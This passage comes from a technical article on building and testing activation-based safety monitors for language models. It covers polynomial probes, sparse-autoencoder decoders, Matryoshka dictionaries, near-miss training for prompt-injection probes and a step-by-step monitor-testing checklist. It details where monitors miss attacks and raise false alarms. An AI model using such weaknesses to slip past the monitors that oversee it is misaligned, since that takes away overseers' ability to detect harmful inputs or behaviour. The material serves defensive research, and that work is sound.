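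The products give the classifier many more weights to fit than a linear probe has. For an activation with 4,096 entries, a linear probe has 4,096 weights, while an unrestricted second-order term would have 8.4 million. Using 64 directions reduces that to about 262,000.

The developer first fits a linear probe and freezes it, then trains a second-order term to improve the probe's predictions, freezes that term, and adds a third-order one. The operator can stop after any term, or use the higher-order terms only for prompts on which the lower-order terms give uncertain predictions, as in a cascade.

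Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks. The table shows F1 on the test prompts.

| Model | Linear probe | Fifth-order polynomial | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.880 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.855 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.879 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.838 |

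The polynomial beat the linear probe on all four models, but by less than 0.01 on average. Gains were larger for some categories of harm, reaching 10% higher accuracy on certain models. Changing the prompts lowered every probe's score by far more than the polynomial's average gain. The polynomials scored 0.97 to 0.98 on held-out prompts from the training collection, about 0.09 to 0.13 higher than on the test prompts.

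It is also unclear how much of the small gain comes from undoing overlap, since a non-linear classifier can help for other reasons, and F1 doesn't show whether recall improved at a very low false-alarm rate. The extra computation is tiny compared with running the model, so overfitting is the greater concern. The researchers trained on about 87,000 prompts and expect the method to need stronger regularisation with small datasets, but they didn't test this.

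### Subtracting features already found

An ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once, so a strong feature can wrongly activate an overlapping latent. An *iterative decoder* corrects its first estimate based on how well the latents it has found reconstruct the activation.

With the earlier directions for "cat", (1, 0), and "happy", (0.6, 0.8), a happy text without cats scores 1 for "happy" and 0.6 for "cat". *Matching pursuit* picks the latent with the highest score, here "happy", and subtracts its contribution. This leaves an activation of zero, so "cat" now scores 0 and the false alarm disappears.

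Vompa proposes IHT-SAE, which adjusts all the scores together. In this example, the first readings rebuild the activation as (1.2, 0.8), which is 0.6 too high along "cat". With a step size of 0.5, the first correction lowers the "cat" score from 0.6 to 0.3, and the next lowers it to about 0.2. After each correction, the decoder keeps only the k highest scores. Matching pursuit adds at most one latent per step, so it needs roughly as many steps as there are active features, while IHT-SAE can use any number of steps. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary SAE.

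Running 16 steps of IHT-SAE raised the share of variance explained from 70% to 76% on an image model, but the share stayed at 99.9% on the language model Qwen3-4B. Vompa also replaced the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and measured how much its prediction loss rose.

| Decoder | Rise in Qwen3-4B's loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Top-K | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 0.132 |
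| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.041 |

Vompa attributes matching pursuit's better result to the few extreme values in language-model activations, which the method can subtract before it reads weaker features.

A decoder can rebuild an activation well from the wrong features. Suppose a text contains two features, "cat" along (1, 0) and "legal" along (0, 1), so its activation is (1, 1). If the dictionary also has a latent along (0.71, 0.71) for something absent from the text, that latent scores 1.41 and the other two score 1. Matching pursuit picks it first and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing. The rebuilt activation is perfect, but the decoder has raised one false alarm and missed both features in the text.

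Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found evidence of this problem in artificial data with known features. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better than any other type, but their latents were poor detectors. When the researchers increased the overlap by putting the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but their F1 fell, because they had learned to use the overlaps instead of finding the true features.

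The lower loss on Qwen3-4B is therefore weak evidence that matching pursuit would make a better monitor. The study with known features didn't test IHT-SAE, so IHT-SAE latents could be better or worse detectors than ordinary ones. Non-linear decoding has worked well on artificial data when the decoder was given the true directions, which suggests learning those directions is the harder part.

### Dictionaries that keep general concepts

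A *Matryoshka SAE* is designed to prevent absorption, in which a latent for a broad concept stops firing on cases that have their own narrower latent. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train nested dictionaries together. The smallest contains only the first few latents, and each larger one adds more. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and training minimises the sum of their errors.

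In the earlier example, the word "short" has the activation s + t, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for "short". Suppose the small dictionary has a latent for s but not for t. Its squared error on "short" is 1 if the s latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. An ordinary dictionary doesn't have this extra error when its s latent fails to fire, because its "short" latent can reconstruct both s and t.

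In an artificial hierarchy of features, a standard SAE's general latents stopped firing when a narrower feature was present, while a Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs also had less of this absorption than standard ones, and a few of their latents were better at detecting a concept. They reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and took somewhat longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that separate training runs may not produce the same useful latents, so an operator who retrains the SAE would have to test the monitor again.

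Chanin and colleagues point out that the small inner dictionaries also have too few latents for all the features, which causes hedging, where one latent mixes correlated features. Hedging adds some of the narrow feature to the broad latent and absorption subtracts some, so the two effects can cancel. Matryoshka SAEs can balance the two by reweighting the dictionaries' errors. With a multiplier of about 0.75, these balanced SAEs did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmark measures.

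The main risk for a monitor is that a latent in a small dictionary mixes in features that tend to occur with its target. In the test with known features, even Matryoshka latents did worse than probes trained on labels.

### Training on near misses

Adding near-miss negatives to the training data can make a probe cancel an overlap that caused no errors on the original data. If the training texts for the "cat" probe include no happy ones, the direction (1, 0) makes no errors on them. When happy texts without cats are added, the overlap of 0.6 causes training errors. Training then moves the probe towards the corrected direction from earlier, (1, −0.75).

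To find out whether this correction has caused misses, such as the earlier one on a text about cats and the law, the developer needs target texts that combine cats with other subjects, not just harmless examples.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes that detect planted instructions in the documents and messages an AI agent reads, using near misses. The training data for such probes usually consists of moments when the agent has just read planted text and, as harmless examples, other moments from the same tasks. The two groups also differ in timing, length and formatting. A classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest document, distinguished the groups with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 without reading the model's activations.

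The researchers added two kinds of near miss. A *clean twin* is the same moment in the same task without the planted text, and a *look-alike* has the attack's formatting but a harmless message. They also added attacks without the special formatting as target examples. The table shows the median over six models for new tasks in familiar applications. Both rows use the same type of classifier and a threshold of 0.5.

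| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Unformatted attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 59% | 95% | 97% |
| With near misses | 17% | 11% | 96% |

Adding one kind of near miss mainly reduced false alarms on that kind. At a fixed layer, adding only twins cut the false alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22% but left the rate on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut the rate on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left the rate on twins at 37%.

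The benefit carried over only partly to harmless messages in new formats. The look-alikes used in training all had the same attack format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless messages into two other formats, including one that begins with "TODO:", the improved probe still flagged 49% of them, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on the usual data.

In applications outside its training data, the improved probe still raised few false alarms, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught 58% of unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for a standard probe. When the researchers instead set the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's normal documents, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the improved probe caught 74%. A threshold this strict already excludes most clean twins, so training on near misses had fewer false alarms left to prevent.

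Most of these false alarms probably came from confounding rather than overlap. A text classifier that only counts words, and so has no activations that could overlap, flagged 81% of look-alikes when trained on the usual data and 4% when trained with the near misses. Training with the near misses can remove false alarms caused by overlap only to the extent that the layer has spare dimensions.

Developers can't write near misses for every combination of concepts. With 1,000 concepts, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Large samples of ordinary traffic help with common combinations. For rarer ones, developers can add false alarms to the next round of training, but only after the alarms occur in use.

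### Testing one monitor

A developer can test a monitor in the following order, keeping the examples for each step separate from the training data.

1. **Try to do without the model.** Train a simple classifier on text length, position in the conversation and word counts. If it does nearly as well as the monitor, the test data can't show that the monitor detects the target.
2. **Test near-miss negatives.** For each kind of target, write a version without the harmful part and a harmless version with the same format and vocabulary. Leave at least one whole kind out of training, since success on familiar kinds may not carry over.
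3. **Combine subjects.** Mix harmless subjects that pass separately, especially those that score just below the threshold. Two scores of 0.3 are more likely to add up to a false alarm than two scores near zero.
4. **Collect fresh positive examples.** Use a source that didn't supply training data, and don't select examples by the monitor's score. Include weak targets, other languages and targets mixed with unrelated subjects.
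5. **Set the threshold on independent harmless traffic.** Use whole, unrelated conversations from the application where the monitor will run. A false-alarm limit of 1% takes at least 299 of them, as calculated earlier.
6. **Measure both error rates at that threshold.** Use harmless traffic that played no part in setting the threshold, along with the fresh positive examples. If the results lead the developer to change the monitor or its threshold, the next measurement needs new examples.
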